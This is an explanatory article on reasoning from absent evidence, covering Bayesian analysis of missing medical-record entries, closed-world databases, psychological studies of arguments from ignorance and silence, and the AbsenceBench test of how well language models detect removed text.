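# How well language models reason about evidence that should be present but is absent

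## When missing evidence counts as evidence

Absence of evidence means that someone expected to find an observation, a record or a statement but did not. Doctors, historians and auditors routinely reason from such gaps, as do the computer systems that now read documents for them. For example, a doctor who wants to prescribe amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, may find no mention of a penicillin allergy in the patient's record. The doctor then has to decide whether this means the patient can take the drug.

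Whether a missing entry in a medical record counts as evidence depends on how staff keep the record. If a nurse asks every patient about allergies on admission and writes down each one, the lack of a penicillin entry is a good reason to think that the patient isn't allergic to it. If staff note allergies only when the subject comes up, the missing entry is very weak evidence. The record looks the same in both cases, so the doctor also needs to know something about how staff collected the information.

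Inferences like this resemble the argument from ignorance, which concludes that a claim is false because nobody has shown it true, or true because nobody has shown it false. The astronomer Carl Sagan considered this a fallacy. The philosopher Douglas Walton noted that some arguments from ignorance are sound because they rest on the further premise that I would have evidence of the claim if it were true. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) describes both positions and examines cases where that premise is only probable. The doctor's problem is one of these cases, because even a careful nurse sometimes forgets to write down an allergy.

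### Bayes' rule for a missing observation

Let H be the claim that the patient is allergic to penicillin, and E the discovery of an entry for it in the record. The odds of H are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false. When a reader looks for E and does not find it, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

P(H | not-E) / P(not-H | not-E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(not-E | H) / P(not-E | not-H)]

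The new odds that the patient is allergic are the old odds times a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability that the entry would be missing if the patient is allergic, divided by the probability that it would be missing if the patient is not. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Missing evidence therefore counts against a claim only when it is less likely to be missing if the claim is true than if the claim is false.

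A second result follows from the law of total probability, which splits the chance of H over the two things that can happen when the reader looks:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

The two weights, P(E) and P(not-E), add up to 1. As Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* puts it, the prior probability is a weighted mix of the two later ones and has to lie between them. So if finding the entry would raise belief in the allergy, not finding it must lower that belief. The only exception is a search whose result the reader already knows for certain. Rearranging the equation also gives the size of the drop:

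P(H) − P(H | not-E) = [P(H | E) − P(H)] × P(E) / P(not-E)

Missing evidence lowers confidence in a hypothesis less when the reader was unlikely to find it even if the hypothesis were true. In the essay's example, a missing fossil is only weak evidence against a theory of descent, because fossils form so rarely that nobody should have expected to find that one.

Now some numbers for the allergy record. Suppose that 10% of patients are allergic to penicillin, and that 2% of the patients who are not allergic have a false entry anyway. In one hospital the staff record 90% of real allergies; in another they record 20%. For every 1,000 patients, this gives:

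| | 90% of real allergies recorded | 20% of real allergies recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Allergic, with an entry | 90 | 20 |
| Allergic, no entry | 10 | 80 |
| Not allergic, with a false entry | 18 | 18 |
| Not allergic, no entry | 882 | 882 |
| Chance of allergy if there is an entry | 83% | 53% |
| Chance of allergy if there is no entry | 1.1% | 8.3% |

The prior odds of an allergy are 1 to 9. At the first hospital, the likelihood ratio for a missing entry is 0.10/0.98, or about 0.10, so a missing entry lowers the chance of an allergy from 10% to about 1.1%. At the second, the ratio is 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82, and the chance falls only to about 8.3%. If the staff recorded only 2% of real allergies, an entry would be equally common among patients with and without allergies, and a missing entry would leave the chance at 10%.

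The 10% and the 2% are round figures for illustration. About 10% of people report a penicillin allergy, but fewer than 1% truly have one, according to Shankaran, Adochio and colleagues (2025), in *An inpatient antimicrobial stewardship team driven penicillin allergy delabeling protocol*. With a true rate of 1% and false entries for 9% of everyone else, an entry in the better record would mean only about a 9% chance of a real allergy. A missing entry would still cut the chance to about a ninth, from 1% to 0.11%. False entries make an entry much less informative but barely change what a reader can learn from a missing one, which depends almost entirely on how many real allergies are recorded.

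That share varies a lot in practice. In *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation Between Primary Care and Hospital*, Bakor and Ramírez (2026) checked two record systems for 223 patients with medication allergies at a Madrid hospital. The hospital system listed an allergy for 81.6% of them and the primary-care system for 55.6%. With those rates in the worked example, a patient with no entry would still have a 2.0% chance of allergy using the hospital system and a 4.8% chance using the primary-care system. Both figures are probably too low, because the study could not include patients whose allergy was never recorded, and for 12 of the 88 patients with entries in both systems, the two named entirely different drugs. One patient whose allergy was missing from the electronic record received amoxicillin and went into anaphylactic shock. The prescribing software had raised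 no alert because there was no entry to trigger one.

### When the saying is good advice

This seems to contradict the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, used it in 2002 after United Nations inspectors had failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Stephens argues that the saying is false as a general rule, and gives three conditions under which a failed search is evidence of absence. The searcher must not already be certain that the claim being tested is true. What they look for must be more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, which Stephens calls the condition of genuine evidence. They must also take into account everything else they know.

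His example for the last of these is a cabin in the snow. A lack of bear tracks outside is normally evidence that no bear has come by. But if a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying at the cabin, clean snow is equally likely with or without a bear, so it is no longer evidence. The same is true for someone who never looks outside, since that person will see no tracks either way. Rumsfeld would have been right if the inspectors had never gone to Iraq. But they did go, and as long as a search was more likely to turn up suspicious sites if the weapons existed than if they did not, finding none lowered the probability that they existed, though possibly not by much.

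The condition for genuine evidence is harder to apply than it looks, because a claim can be false in more than one way. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* takes an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who connected it with the internment of Japanese-Americans in the Second World War. In February 1942 Earl Warren of California told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese-Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He took it to mean that a secret organisation, a Fifth Column, was waiting to act. The essay argues that an absence of sabotage is even more probable if there is no Fifth Column than if one is waiting, so it should have made Warren less sure that one existed.

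A commenter on the essay objected that there were three possibilities to compare: no saboteurs, scattered saboteurs acting alone, and a disciplined organisation. The objection is a good one, because whether silence counts against a claim can depend on exactly what the claim is. If each possibility starts with a chance of one third, and the probability of quiet under each is 100%, 20% and 80% respectively, then after a quiet period the chances become 50%, 10% and 40%. The chance of a disciplined organisation rises from 33% to 40% because the quiet has made scattered saboteurs much less likely. But the chance of saboteurs of any kind, which was the danger Warren was warning about, falls from 67% to 50%.

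Stephens suggests that the false rule survives partly because people hear it as a point of logic. A missing entry does not prove that the patient has no allergy, and no finite number of failed searches proves that there is no life on other planets. The rule also survives because of statistics, where it is the title of a much-cited 1995 paper by Douglas Altman and Martin Bland and corrects a common mistake. Researchers usually test whether their data would be surprising if a treatment had no effect. When the data are not surprising, many of them write that there is no effect, but the test starts by assuming no effect, so it cannot measure how likely that is. In *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, Halsey (2025) estimates that around half of papers misreport such results.

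The strength of a null result as evidence depends on how likely the study was to detect an effect, just as the strength of a missing entry depends on how the staff keep records. *Replication of null results* (2024) gives the standard example of a study with 80% power, which has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size and a 20% chance of missing it. If the study also has the usual 5% false positive rate, a null result has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, which is reasonably good evidence against an effect of that size. At 20% power, the ratio is 0.84, and the null result provides almost no evidence.

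The same data can also be strong evidence against one claim and very weak evidence against a more modest one. Halsey imagines a study of stress hormones in zebra finches that finds almost no difference between two kinds of aviary. This result is 11 times more probable if there is no difference than if there is a large one, but only 1.35 times more probable than if there is a moderate one. Halsey cites the statistician Richard Royall's proposal to treat a ratio of 8 as moderately strong evidence and 32 as strong. By that scale, a missing entry is moderately strong evidence against an allergy in the good record, where the ratio is 9.8 to 1, but not in the poor record, where it is 1.2 to 1.

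Stephens says explicitly that his argument gives only the direction in which belief should move. Contrary to the saying, missing evidence should change belief, but often only very slightly. A doctor at the second hospital who took the saying literally would ignore real but tiny evidence. Treating the missing entry as clearance to prescribe would be a much worse mistake, because it would be wrong for one patient in 12.

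### Closed-world and open-world readings

Computer scientists faced the same problem in deciding how a database should answer questions about facts nobody had entered. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, distinguished two policies. Under the closed-world assumption, a system treats whatever it cannot prove from the database as false, while under the open-world assumption, it treats it as unknown. The closed-world assumption suits an airline's database because the airline enters every flight it runs. If no entry has Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, we can conclude that the flight does not connect them.

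Reiter's other example shows the drawback of each policy. A school has four teachers, *a* to *d*, and three students, *A* to *C*. The database records that *a* teaches *A* and *B*, *b* teaches *B*, and *c* teaches *C*. Asked who does not teach *B*, a system using the open-world reading can name nobody, since no entry states that any teacher does *not* teach *B*. Under the closed-world reading it answers *c* and *d*, as any person would. To answer such questions, the open-world system would also need the eight negative facts, and in any realistic database these vastly outnumber the positive ones. The closed-world reading makes it unnecessary to enter them, but Reiter warned that it presumes total knowledge. If the school secretary were unsure whether *a* teaches *C* and left the pair out, the system would answer that *a* does not teach *C*.

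Closed-world reasoning can even produce contradictions. Suppose a patient took penicillin and a sulfa drug on the same day and developed a rash, and the doctor wrote that one or the other was to blame. The note doesn't establish which drug, so a strict closed-world reader would deny both allergies and contradict the note. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in databases that contain no "either-or" statements of this sort, which are a large and common class.

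A closed-world conclusion is also provisional. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* describes a wiring system in which users report only the switches that are up, and the program infers that all the others are down. This works because users leave out a switch only when it is down, not when they haven't checked it. If a user later reports that one of those switches is up, the program has to withdraw its conclusion about that switch. In ordinary deductive logic, by contrast, a new fact never cancels an old conclusion.

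In terms of Bayes' rule, the two readings are opposite ends of a scale. The closed-world reader assumes that every true item is on the list, which makes P(not-E | H) zero and the claim certainly false. The open-world reader concludes nothing from the gap. Most real records lie somewhere in between, depending on the question. A question's scope is the set of things it is about (a source can also have a claimed scope), and coverage is how much of that scope a source or search has examined. An allergy list may cover medicines thoroughly and foods not at all. Over-closure is answering "no" from a source that does not cover the question, and under-closure is answering "unknown" when a complete source justifies "no".

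Designers of health records try to make clear why information is missing. HL7, the organisation behind a widely used standard for exchanging medical data, asks systems to distinguish three cases: the patient has no known allergies, the document omits allergies as irrelevant, or nobody reviewed them. HL7's *List Empty Reasons* (2023) has six codes for empty lists. "Nil known" means that a clinician has made reasonable enquiries and found nothing to list, and software must not enter it by default. The other codes cover lists that are empty because nobody asked, someone withheld the contents, the information was unavailable (the patient was unconscious, for instance), work on the list has not begun, or the list has closed. Only "nil known" is a reason to think that the patient has no allergies. Oracle's *AllergyIntolerance REST Endpoints* follows the open-world reading, with a separate code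 for "no known allergies" and an empty reply to a query meaning that nobody asked.

Paper records rarely offer that help. In *Quality of Drug Allergy Documentation in a Resource-Limited Paper-Based Hospital in Pakistan*, Obeidat, Ud Din and colleagues (2026) checked the files of 88 general ward patients for any explicit allergy status, including "no known drug allergy". They found one in 94.3% of the drug charts, which have a space for it, and in 25.0% of the clinical notes. These rates measure how often anyone had recorded a status, whatever it was, so they are not equivalent to the similar 90% and 20% in the worked example. For three patients in four, a doctor would have found no allergy in the clinical notes because nobody had recorded a status there.

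### Language models and the steps of the inference

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents and check them. The prompt is the text that a person or another program gives the model, including the question, any instructions and often the documents themselves. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine, a set of files or a programming environment, over several steps. An LLM (large language model) judge is a language model that grades or checks another system's output.

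Researchers who ask a model to list what is missing from a text often score it with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of listed items that are actually missing, and recall is the share of missing items that the model lists. If a report lacks ten required items and a model lists eight, six of them correctly, its precision is 75%, its recall is 60%, and its F1 is about 67%. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model cannot get a high score by listing every possible item.

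Language models and doctors both need several steps to draw an inference from absence, and a mistake at any step can make the conclusion wrong. They must first expect an entry to be there. A reader who does not know that amoxicillin is a penicillin has no reason to wonder about the blank. They must then notice that the entry is missing by comparing what is on the page with what should be there. This is an odd task for a reader of text, because no word marks where the missing entry would have been.

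Judging coverage means estimating how likely the entry would be to appear if the allergy were real, and the two hospitals in the worked example differ in this likelihood. If coverage is poor, the reader may be able to improve it by searching further, for example by checking the drug chart after the clinical notes.

The last step is to act by answering "no", answering "unknown", asking for more information, or abstaining, which means declining to give a definite answer that the information does not support. The right choice depends on the stakes as well as the probability. In both hospitals a patient with no entry is probably not allergic, but the chance of an allergy is 1.1% in the first and 8.3% in the second, a large difference when the allergy could cause anaphylactic shock. With a record like the second hospital's, the doctor should ask the patient.

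## How people judge arguments from missing evidence

A doctor who takes a blank allergy entry to mean that the patient has no allergy is arguing from ignorance, which logic textbooks have long listed as a fallacy. The name comes from the philosopher John Locke, who used it in 1690 for a different tactic, telling an opponent either to accept a proof or to produce a better one. According to *Ignorance*, an entry from the French research group ICAR, Locke objected that my failure to think of a better view does not show that yours is right. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, points out that Locke's definition doesn't mention missing evidence, and reads it as a complaint about unfair debating.

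The modern meaning of "argument from ignorance" is the one in textbooks such as Irving Copi and Carl Cohen's *Introduction to Logic*, and the usual example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002) uses a pair of medieval-style proofs to illustrate a good reason to distrust this form of argument. One concludes that God exists because nobody has proved that God does not exist, and the other concludes that God does not exist because nobody has proved that God exists. In deductive logic, true premises must guarantee a true conclusion, so a form that leads from true premises to both a claim and its denial is invalid.

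People often argue that a drug is safe because no one has found any side effects, and after enough testing this is a reasonable argument. Formal logic has trouble distinguishing it from the textbook fallacy that ghosts exist because no one has proved they don't, since the two arguments can share a structure. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, proposed that the textbook examples are weak inductive arguments, whose premises give only a little support to their conclusions. On this view, arguments of the same form can be strong or weak depending on their content.

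### Strength as a probability

Oaksford and Hahn measure the strength of an argument by how probable its conclusion is, given the evidence. Let T be the claim that a drug is toxic and e a test that shows a toxic effect. The positive argument says that the drug is toxic because a test showed an effect, and the negative argument says that it is not toxic because a test showed none. Their strengths are:

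P(T | e) = P(e | T) × P(T) / [P(e | T) × P(T) + P(e | not-T) × P(not-T)]

P(not-T | not-e) = P(not-e | not-T) × P(not-T) / [P(not-e | not-T) × P(not-T) + P(not-e | T) × P(T)]

The test's sensitivity, P(e | T), is the chance that a toxic drug tests positive, and its selectivity, P(not-e | not-T), is the chance that a harmless drug tests negative. Suppose the drug has a 50% chance of being toxic, and the test has a sensitivity of 70% and a selectivity of 95%. A positive result then makes it 93% likely that the drug is toxic, while a negative result makes it only 76% likely that the drug is harmless. With a starting chance of 50% and a test that is better than chance, the positive argument is stronger whenever selectivity is higher than sensitivity. Oaksford and Hahn argue that many clinical and psychological tests have higher selectivity than sensitivity, which would explain why people tend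 to find negative arguments less convincing.

This does not always hold, because the starting probability also matters. In the earlier example of a hospital that records 90% of real allergies, an entry made an allergy 83% likely, while a missing entry made it 98.9% likely that the patient had none. The negative argument's conclusion ended up more probable mostly because 90% of patients had no allergy to begin with. An entry still changed the odds far more than a missing entry did. An argument's strength can mean either how probable its conclusion ends up or how much the evidence changed its odds, and the two measures can rank arguments in opposite orders.

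Hahn and Oaksford (2006) argue in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* that the ghost argument is weak because we have no test that would reliably detect ghosts, and because most of us already think ghosts are unlikely to exist.

### Do people's ratings follow Bayes' rule?

Oaksford and Hahn tested their proposal with short invented dialogues in which one character tries to convince another of something, such as that a drug has no side effects. They varied whether the argument was positive or negative, whether it rested on one study or 50, and how strongly the listener already believed the conclusion. As Bayes' rule predicts, people found arguments more convincing when they were positive, when they rested on more evidence, and when the listener's prior belief was stronger.

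The experiment used only two topics, and its manipulations were obvious. Listeners said stilted things like "I weakly believe that this drug has no side effects", and hardly anyone could miss the difference between one study and 50. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir therefore tried subtler versions in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (2005). They gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University dialogues about privatising public transport, cloning, international environmental law and language acquisition. The listener was either "fairly convinced" of the conclusion or only "sort of believed" it. The researchers varied the source of the evidence instead of the number of studies. In the transport dialogue, the source was either a non-governmental research body or passers-by in a television street interview. Participants rated how convinced the listener should now be, from 0 to 10.

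Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27. Ratings averaged 4.47 when the listener was fairly convinced to begin with and 4.32 when the listener sort of believed. These differences were statistically significant but much smaller than the effect of the source, with averages of 5.58 for the more reliable source and 3.21 for the less reliable one. The ratings moved in the right direction, but we can't tell whether they moved by the right amount, because nobody asked the participants what probability they attached to "fairly convinced" or how reliable they thought the passers-by were.

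It is also unclear what the negative versions were testing. In the negative version of the transport dialogue, the speaker argued that privatisation is *not* beneficial, which seems closer to a source denying a claim than to a source saying nothing about it.

Hahn and colleagues' second experiment comes nearer to real silence. It also deals with an objection about the ghosts, which is that their argument goes from a lack of evidence *against* something to its existence, whereas the drug argument goes from a lack of evidence *for* something to its non-existence. Perhaps only the ghost pattern is a true fallacy. The researchers wrote four versions of an argument about each of four topics, and 72 undergraduates each read one version per topic. For a secret treaty between two countries, with newspaper archives as the source, the versions were:

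| What the newspapers contain | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| An article says that the treaty exists | It exists |
| No article says that it does not exist | It exists |
| An article says that it does not exist | It does not exist |
| No article says that it exists | It does not exist |

The other topics were whether a book was on the shelf, based on a library catalogue; whether a train stopped, based on a timetable; and whether staff had carried out a routine procedure, based on medical notes. Both arguments from silence were always weaker than the plain positive argument in the first row. The ghost pattern, in the second row, averaged 3.36 out of 10, but it scored 6.16 for the library book, significantly more than the 4.0 for the pattern in the last row. One likely reason is that a catalogue normally shows when a book is out on loan, so a reader who sees no such notice can expect to find the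 book. The two patterns did not differ significantly for the treaty, and the ghost pattern was weaker for the other two topics.

An average above zero is weak evidence that the ghost pattern is not always a fallacy, since people seldom use the very end of a scale. The library result is much better evidence because the ranking of the two patterns changed with the topic, which a rule about the form of the argument can't explain.

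### Epistemic closure and faint praise

A catalogue and a newspaper archive differ in epistemic closure, the condition that if something were so, we would know it. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* traces the term to the linguist Benoît de Cornulier and compares it to Reiter's closed-world assumption. Hahn and colleagues treat closure as a matter of degree. Suppose you ask the organiser of an office picnic whether Smith is coming, and are told that he hasn't said he isn't. You learn nothing from this if nobody has replied yet, but you can conclude that Smith is coming if everybody has. In between, your confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies.

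To put closure into Bayes' theorem, a reader has to separate a source that denies a claim from one that does not mention it. Let *h* be the claim. The source can affirm it (*e*), deny it (*d*) or say nothing about it (*n*), and the probabilities of these three outcomes add up to 1. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, give the probability that the claim is false after silence, which in this notation is:

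P(not-h | n) = P(n | not-h) × P(not-h) / P(n)

where P(n | not-h) = 1 − P(e | not-h) − P(d | not-h), and P(n) = 1 − P(e) − P(d)

Complete closure makes P(n | h) zero, as in the closed-world reading of a database.

A reference for a mathematics degree that says only that James is punctual and polite will probably hurt his chances. This looks impossible in Bayesian terms, because good news about a person, however slight, should never make us think less of them. Harris and colleagues argue that the reader is also reacting to what the letter leaves out. A maths teacher knows whether James is good at maths and would want to say so if he were.

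Suppose there is a 60% chance that James is a good mathematician. His teacher would leave his mathematical ability out of a letter about him 20% of the time if he is good and 80% of the time if he isn't. If the letter doesn't mention it, the chance that he is good falls from 60% to 27%. If the letter were instead from a tutor who barely knows James and would leave his ability out 90% of the time either way, the same omission would leave the chance at 60%.

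In the experiment, 95 undergraduates read a fictional application from James Driver to study mathematics at Newcastle University and rated from 0 to 100 whether he should get a place. Some then read a sentence saying that he was punctual and "always did his best to look smart", written either by his A-level maths teacher or by a personal tutor who met him once a term. Others first read the teacher's strong praise of his mathematical ability, rated him again, and then read the same sentence about his punctuality and appearance.

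When the teacher gave only the weak sentence, the ratings fell significantly from their starting average of 58. When the same sentence followed strong praise, which had already raised the ratings to 77.5, it raised them a little further, as expected if the harm comes from the missing praise. The sentence had no reliable effect when it came from the tutor. One participant explained that the referee had "left out lots of information about his ability".

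The participants also estimated how likely the teacher or tutor was to affirm, deny or omit James's ability if he had it and if he lacked it. Bayes' theorem predicts that people will lower their rating if they think an omission is more likely when he lacks the ability. Of the 62 people who saw only the weak sentence and gave these estimates, 58 thought so, and none of the other four lowered their rating. This is weak support for the prediction, because four people is very few and the tutor's readers showed no reliable drop as a group, even though most of them were among the 58. The predicted and actual ratings had a correlation of 0.43, so the model accounted for about 18% of the differences between individuals. The comparison was also rough, because the estimates were about James's ability and the ratings were about whether he should get a place.

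### Teapots and silent politicians

Bertrand Russell's teapot is the opposite of the teacher's letter. In 1952 Russell asked whether we should believe that a china teapot, too small for anyone on Earth to detect, is orbiting the Sun because no evidence disproves it. We obviously should not. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) explain in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* that we would lack evidence whether the teapot was there or not, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Our failure to see the teapot is therefore no evidence *against* it either, and we reject it because a teapot in space was so improbable to begin with.

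Young and colleagues contrast the teacher's letter with a case in which someone says nothing when their partner accuses them of an affair. Most people would rather deny such a charge, and most are reluctant to lie, so silence is more likely if the charge is true. Silence therefore raises the probability of the claim, unlike in the letter. In the researchers' model, silence depends on what the source wants others to believe, how strongly they want it, how much they know and how bad lying would be for them.

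They tested it on 325 British adults with stories about a politician who ignores a question about tax reforms. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member of parliament from outside the finance department, and was asked the question either in parliament, where lying was illegal, or by a journalist in the street. People took silence about whether the reforms had improved the nation's wealth as a sign that they hadn't, and silence about whether they had worsened its debt as a sign that they had. Both effects were stronger for the minister and in parliament. A separate group of 49 people supplied the starting probabilities, and the resulting predictions explained 98% of the variation among the eight average answers. The researchers found no significant difference between the predicted and actual answers, but with predictions based on only 49 people, the test may have missed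 small differences.

The model predicted people's judgments less well in a study of office gossip with 185 participants. In the study, Keith says nothing when asked whether his colleague Carl has, for example, embezzled money. When Keith was Carl's friend, his silence counted against Carl in the way the model predicted. When Keith was Carl's enemy, his silence counted in Carl's favour, but people drew stronger conclusions when Keith rarely saw Carl at work and when the question came up at a party. The model had predicted stronger conclusions when the two worked together every day and when the question came up at an official inquiry. Young and colleagues suggest that participants expected Keith to avoid getting a colleague into trouble, but have not found a version of the model that includes such loyalty and produces these results. People clearly treat silence as evidence, but to predict how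 much weight they'll give it, researchers need to know every reason people think the source might have for keeping quiet.

### Learning from what never happens

People also learn from absences when there is no source to question, just a series of events in which something has not occurred. They then have to judge whether it never happens or just has not happened yet. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Hsu, Horng, Griffiths and Chater, 2017) studies this judgment. Its Bayesian analysis predicts that an absence should be stronger evidence that something never happens when the absence is less likely to occur by chance.

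Not seeing an event is stronger evidence that it can't happen if it would otherwise be common. Suppose a die is equally likely to be fair or to have no six. A fair die has about a 2.6% chance of showing no six in 20 throws, so after 20 throws without one, the chance that the die is fair falls from 50% to about 2.5%. If the missing event would happen only once in 100 tries, 20 tries without it lower the chance that it is possible only from 50% to 45%. In two experiments, Hsu and colleagues varied how unlikely an absence would be if the missing event were possible, and asked people to judge the patterns in the data. People dismissed some absences as coincidence and took others as a sign of a real pattern, and their judgments were consistent with a simple Bayesian model.

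### What the Bayesian account leaves out

Hinton doubts that closure belongs in a discussion of arguments from ignorance. Someone who has a complete list of World Cup winners and sees that Poland is not on it can deduce that Poland has never won. That person is not ignorant of anything relevant, so Hinton would not call this an argument from ignorance. He also rejects Oaksford and Hahn's remark that the closed-world assumption is rarely justified in real life, citing class attendance lists and football line-ups as counterexamples.

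The first complaint is largely about terminology. The formula gives the right answer for the World Cup list, where P(n | h) is zero, and it also applies when a list is almost complete. That is useful for one of Hinton's own examples, an attendance list, which is better described as nearly closed than closed because students sometimes forget to sign it.

Hinton's more serious point is that records can be incomplete in different ways. We may know that relevant data are missing, as when the list of winners has a blank year, or we may only suspect it. Or the relevant data may have no limit, as with the safety of a drug, which nobody can test on every future patient. When we only suspect a gap, we can use Bayes' rule to average over the possibilities. If there is an 80% chance that a record is complete and a 20% chance that it is missing half its entries, a true item has a 10% chance of being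 absent. But we need some basis for the 80%, and Hinton worries that we often do not know how ignorant we are. Harris and colleagues themselves call finding such probabilities a practical problem for their approach.

Tuzet, in *On the Absence of Evidence*, makes a different distinction, between knowing that there are no footprints in the snow and not knowing whether there are any. He calls the first negative evidence, like a test that found nothing, and only the second an absence of evidence. The Bayesian account can accommodate this distinction because someone who has not looked will see no footprints whether or not there are any, as Stephens argued about bear tracks. It can also handle the gaps in evidence that Tuzet describes in trials. In one of his examples, two men could be a child's father, and the mother has one tested but inexplicably ignores the other. There is no negative result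 for the second man, but the missing test still weakens her case against the first, because she could have been expected to arrange it if she thought it would help.

Legal presumptions are harder to fit in, because a court that lacks evidence of guilt must treat the defendant as innocent without necessarily concluding that the defendant is innocent. Copi called the courtroom the one special context in which an argument from ignorance is not fallacious. *Arguments from Ignorance and the Presumption of Ignorance* recounts Gerald Massey's reply that legal innocence does not entail actual innocence. Tuzet agrees that the presumption is a rule for reaching a decision, and says it is justified mainly by the value the law places on individual liberty.

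Some presumptions rest partly on evidence. Under the McDonnell Douglas rule in US employment law, a job applicant can begin a discrimination case by showing that they were qualified and that the employer chose someone of another race. An employer who then offers no evidence of another reason loses. The judge Richard Posner defended the rule by arguing that an employer with an innocent reason could easily have produced some evidence of it, so the employer's silence is informative.

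*There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* presents arguments from ignorance that are cogent even where closure need not hold. Its subjects include the presumption of innocence and negative practical reasoning, the kind behind Douglas Walton's advice to assume that a gun is loaded if you don't know that it isn't. Someone looking at a gun from across a room wouldn't expect to see whether it was loaded, so the lack of evidence doesn't indicate its state, but the advice is still good. Hinton argues that we infer only that the gun *might* be loaded and act with caution, so this is not really an inference from missing evidence. A Bayesian can explain the advice in much the same way by considering consequences as well as probabilities, because pointing the gun at the floor takes almost no effort and a mistake could kill someone.

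That reply works well for the gun but only partly for the courtroom. The harm of convicting an innocent person can explain why a court should demand strong evidence of guilt, but not why a jury should begin by presuming innocence even if most people who come to trial are guilty. That presumption is a decision about how the state may treat people, which can't be settled by a likelihood ratio.

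## Finding text that has been removed

The simplest test of whether a language model can notice a gap is to give it a complete text and a shortened copy and ask it to list what is missing. Most models did badly on this test in 2025, although it only requires comparing the two texts. Drawing a conclusion from a reference letter that leaves out mathematical ability also requires knowing what such letters usually contain.

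### The AbsenceBench test

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested models on poems, sequences of numbers, and code changes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and edit software together. They removed about 10% of the lines or numbers in each text, gave the model the original and the shortened copy, and asked it to list exactly what was missing. A tiny example with a poem looks like this:

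| Original | Shortened copy |
|---|---|
| And so, to you, who always were | And so, to you, who always were |
| To me, I give these weedy rhymes | In memory of early times |
| In memory of early times | |

The correct answer is the line about weedy rhymes. The copy has no blank where that line was, because the later lines move up.

The real items are much longer. The poems have between 100 and 1,000 lines. The number sequences go up, go down or come in random order, with a step of 1, 4, 7 or 13 between values. The code changes are "diffs", which show the lines a programmer added or deleted, along with some unchanged lines for context. Each has 10 to 200 changed lines, and the researchers removed only changed lines that occur once in the diff. An average item is about 5,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. Fu and colleagues report 4,302 items, but the counts on their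 code page, which ecosyste.ms' *AbsenceBench* (2025) reproduces, add up to only 3,278 (1,191 poems, 1,200 number sequences and 887 code changes).

The score is a micro-F1, which pools the right and wrong answers from all items of one kind before computing precision and recall. With 10% of the lines missing, a model that copied out the whole original would get an F1 of 18%.

### Scores in 2025

The researchers tested 14 models. They ran two of these both with and without a "thinking" mode, which makes them work as reasoning models. An asterisk marks the runs with this mode on.

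| Model | Average | Code changes | Numbers | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash* | 71.2 | 30.9 | 95.4 | 87.3 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet* | 69.6 | 40.0 | 96.0 | 72.7 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 66.9 | 35.7 | 91.4 | 73.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 63.6 | 26.2 | 85.2 | 79.3 |
| o3-mini* | 60.7 | 38.9 | 78.1 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 36.2 | 57.5 | 54.3 |
| Grok-3-mini-Beta* | 44.5 | 36.4 | 56.3 | 40.7 |
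| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 39.4 | 48.1 | 38.4 |
| QwQ-32B* | 40.5 | 31.6 | 57.7 | 32.1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 40.2 | 29.0 | 58.7 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 31.3 | 45.0 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.6 | 28.7 | 37.7 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.4 | 26.8 | 45.4 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1* | 30.4 | 23.1 | 29.5 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-235B* | 23.1 | 24.6 | 18.5 | 26.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 14.7 | 17.3 | 21.9 | 4.9 |

Mixtral scored lower on the poems than it would have by copying them out in full. Most models did best on the numbers, probably because a gap in an ordered sequence can be detected from the numbers that remain. In a copy that begins 117, 125, 129, 133, the first step is twice as large as the others, so a reader can tell that 121 is missing without looking at the original. No model scored above 40% on code changes, and the scores were oddly close together. GPT-4o was within a point of the best model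 on code, although it scored only about half as high as that model on poems.

Thinking raised the average score for Gemini and Claude by only 7.9%, or about five percentage points, and used roughly 8,000 extra tokens per item, about three times the length of the original text. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were writing the document out again to find the gaps. Claude's score on poems fell slightly with thinking on, and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, were among the worst in the test.

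### What made gaps harder to find

Models did worse on longer poems, even within a few thousand tokens. Length mattered much less for numbers and code. Claude's score on poems also dropped from 78.8% to 66.1% when the instructions came after the two texts instead of before them.

More surprisingly, when the researchers varied the share of missing lines from zero to a half, models did better with more lines missing, especially on poems and numbers. They think this is because heavy cutting often removes several lines in a row. Once a model has found the start of such a gap, it can keep copying lines from the original until it reaches one that is still in the edited version. *No More Free Lunch* (2026), which has a similar test with whole sentences removed from a travel book, also describes scattered single deletions as hard and large continuous gaps as easy.

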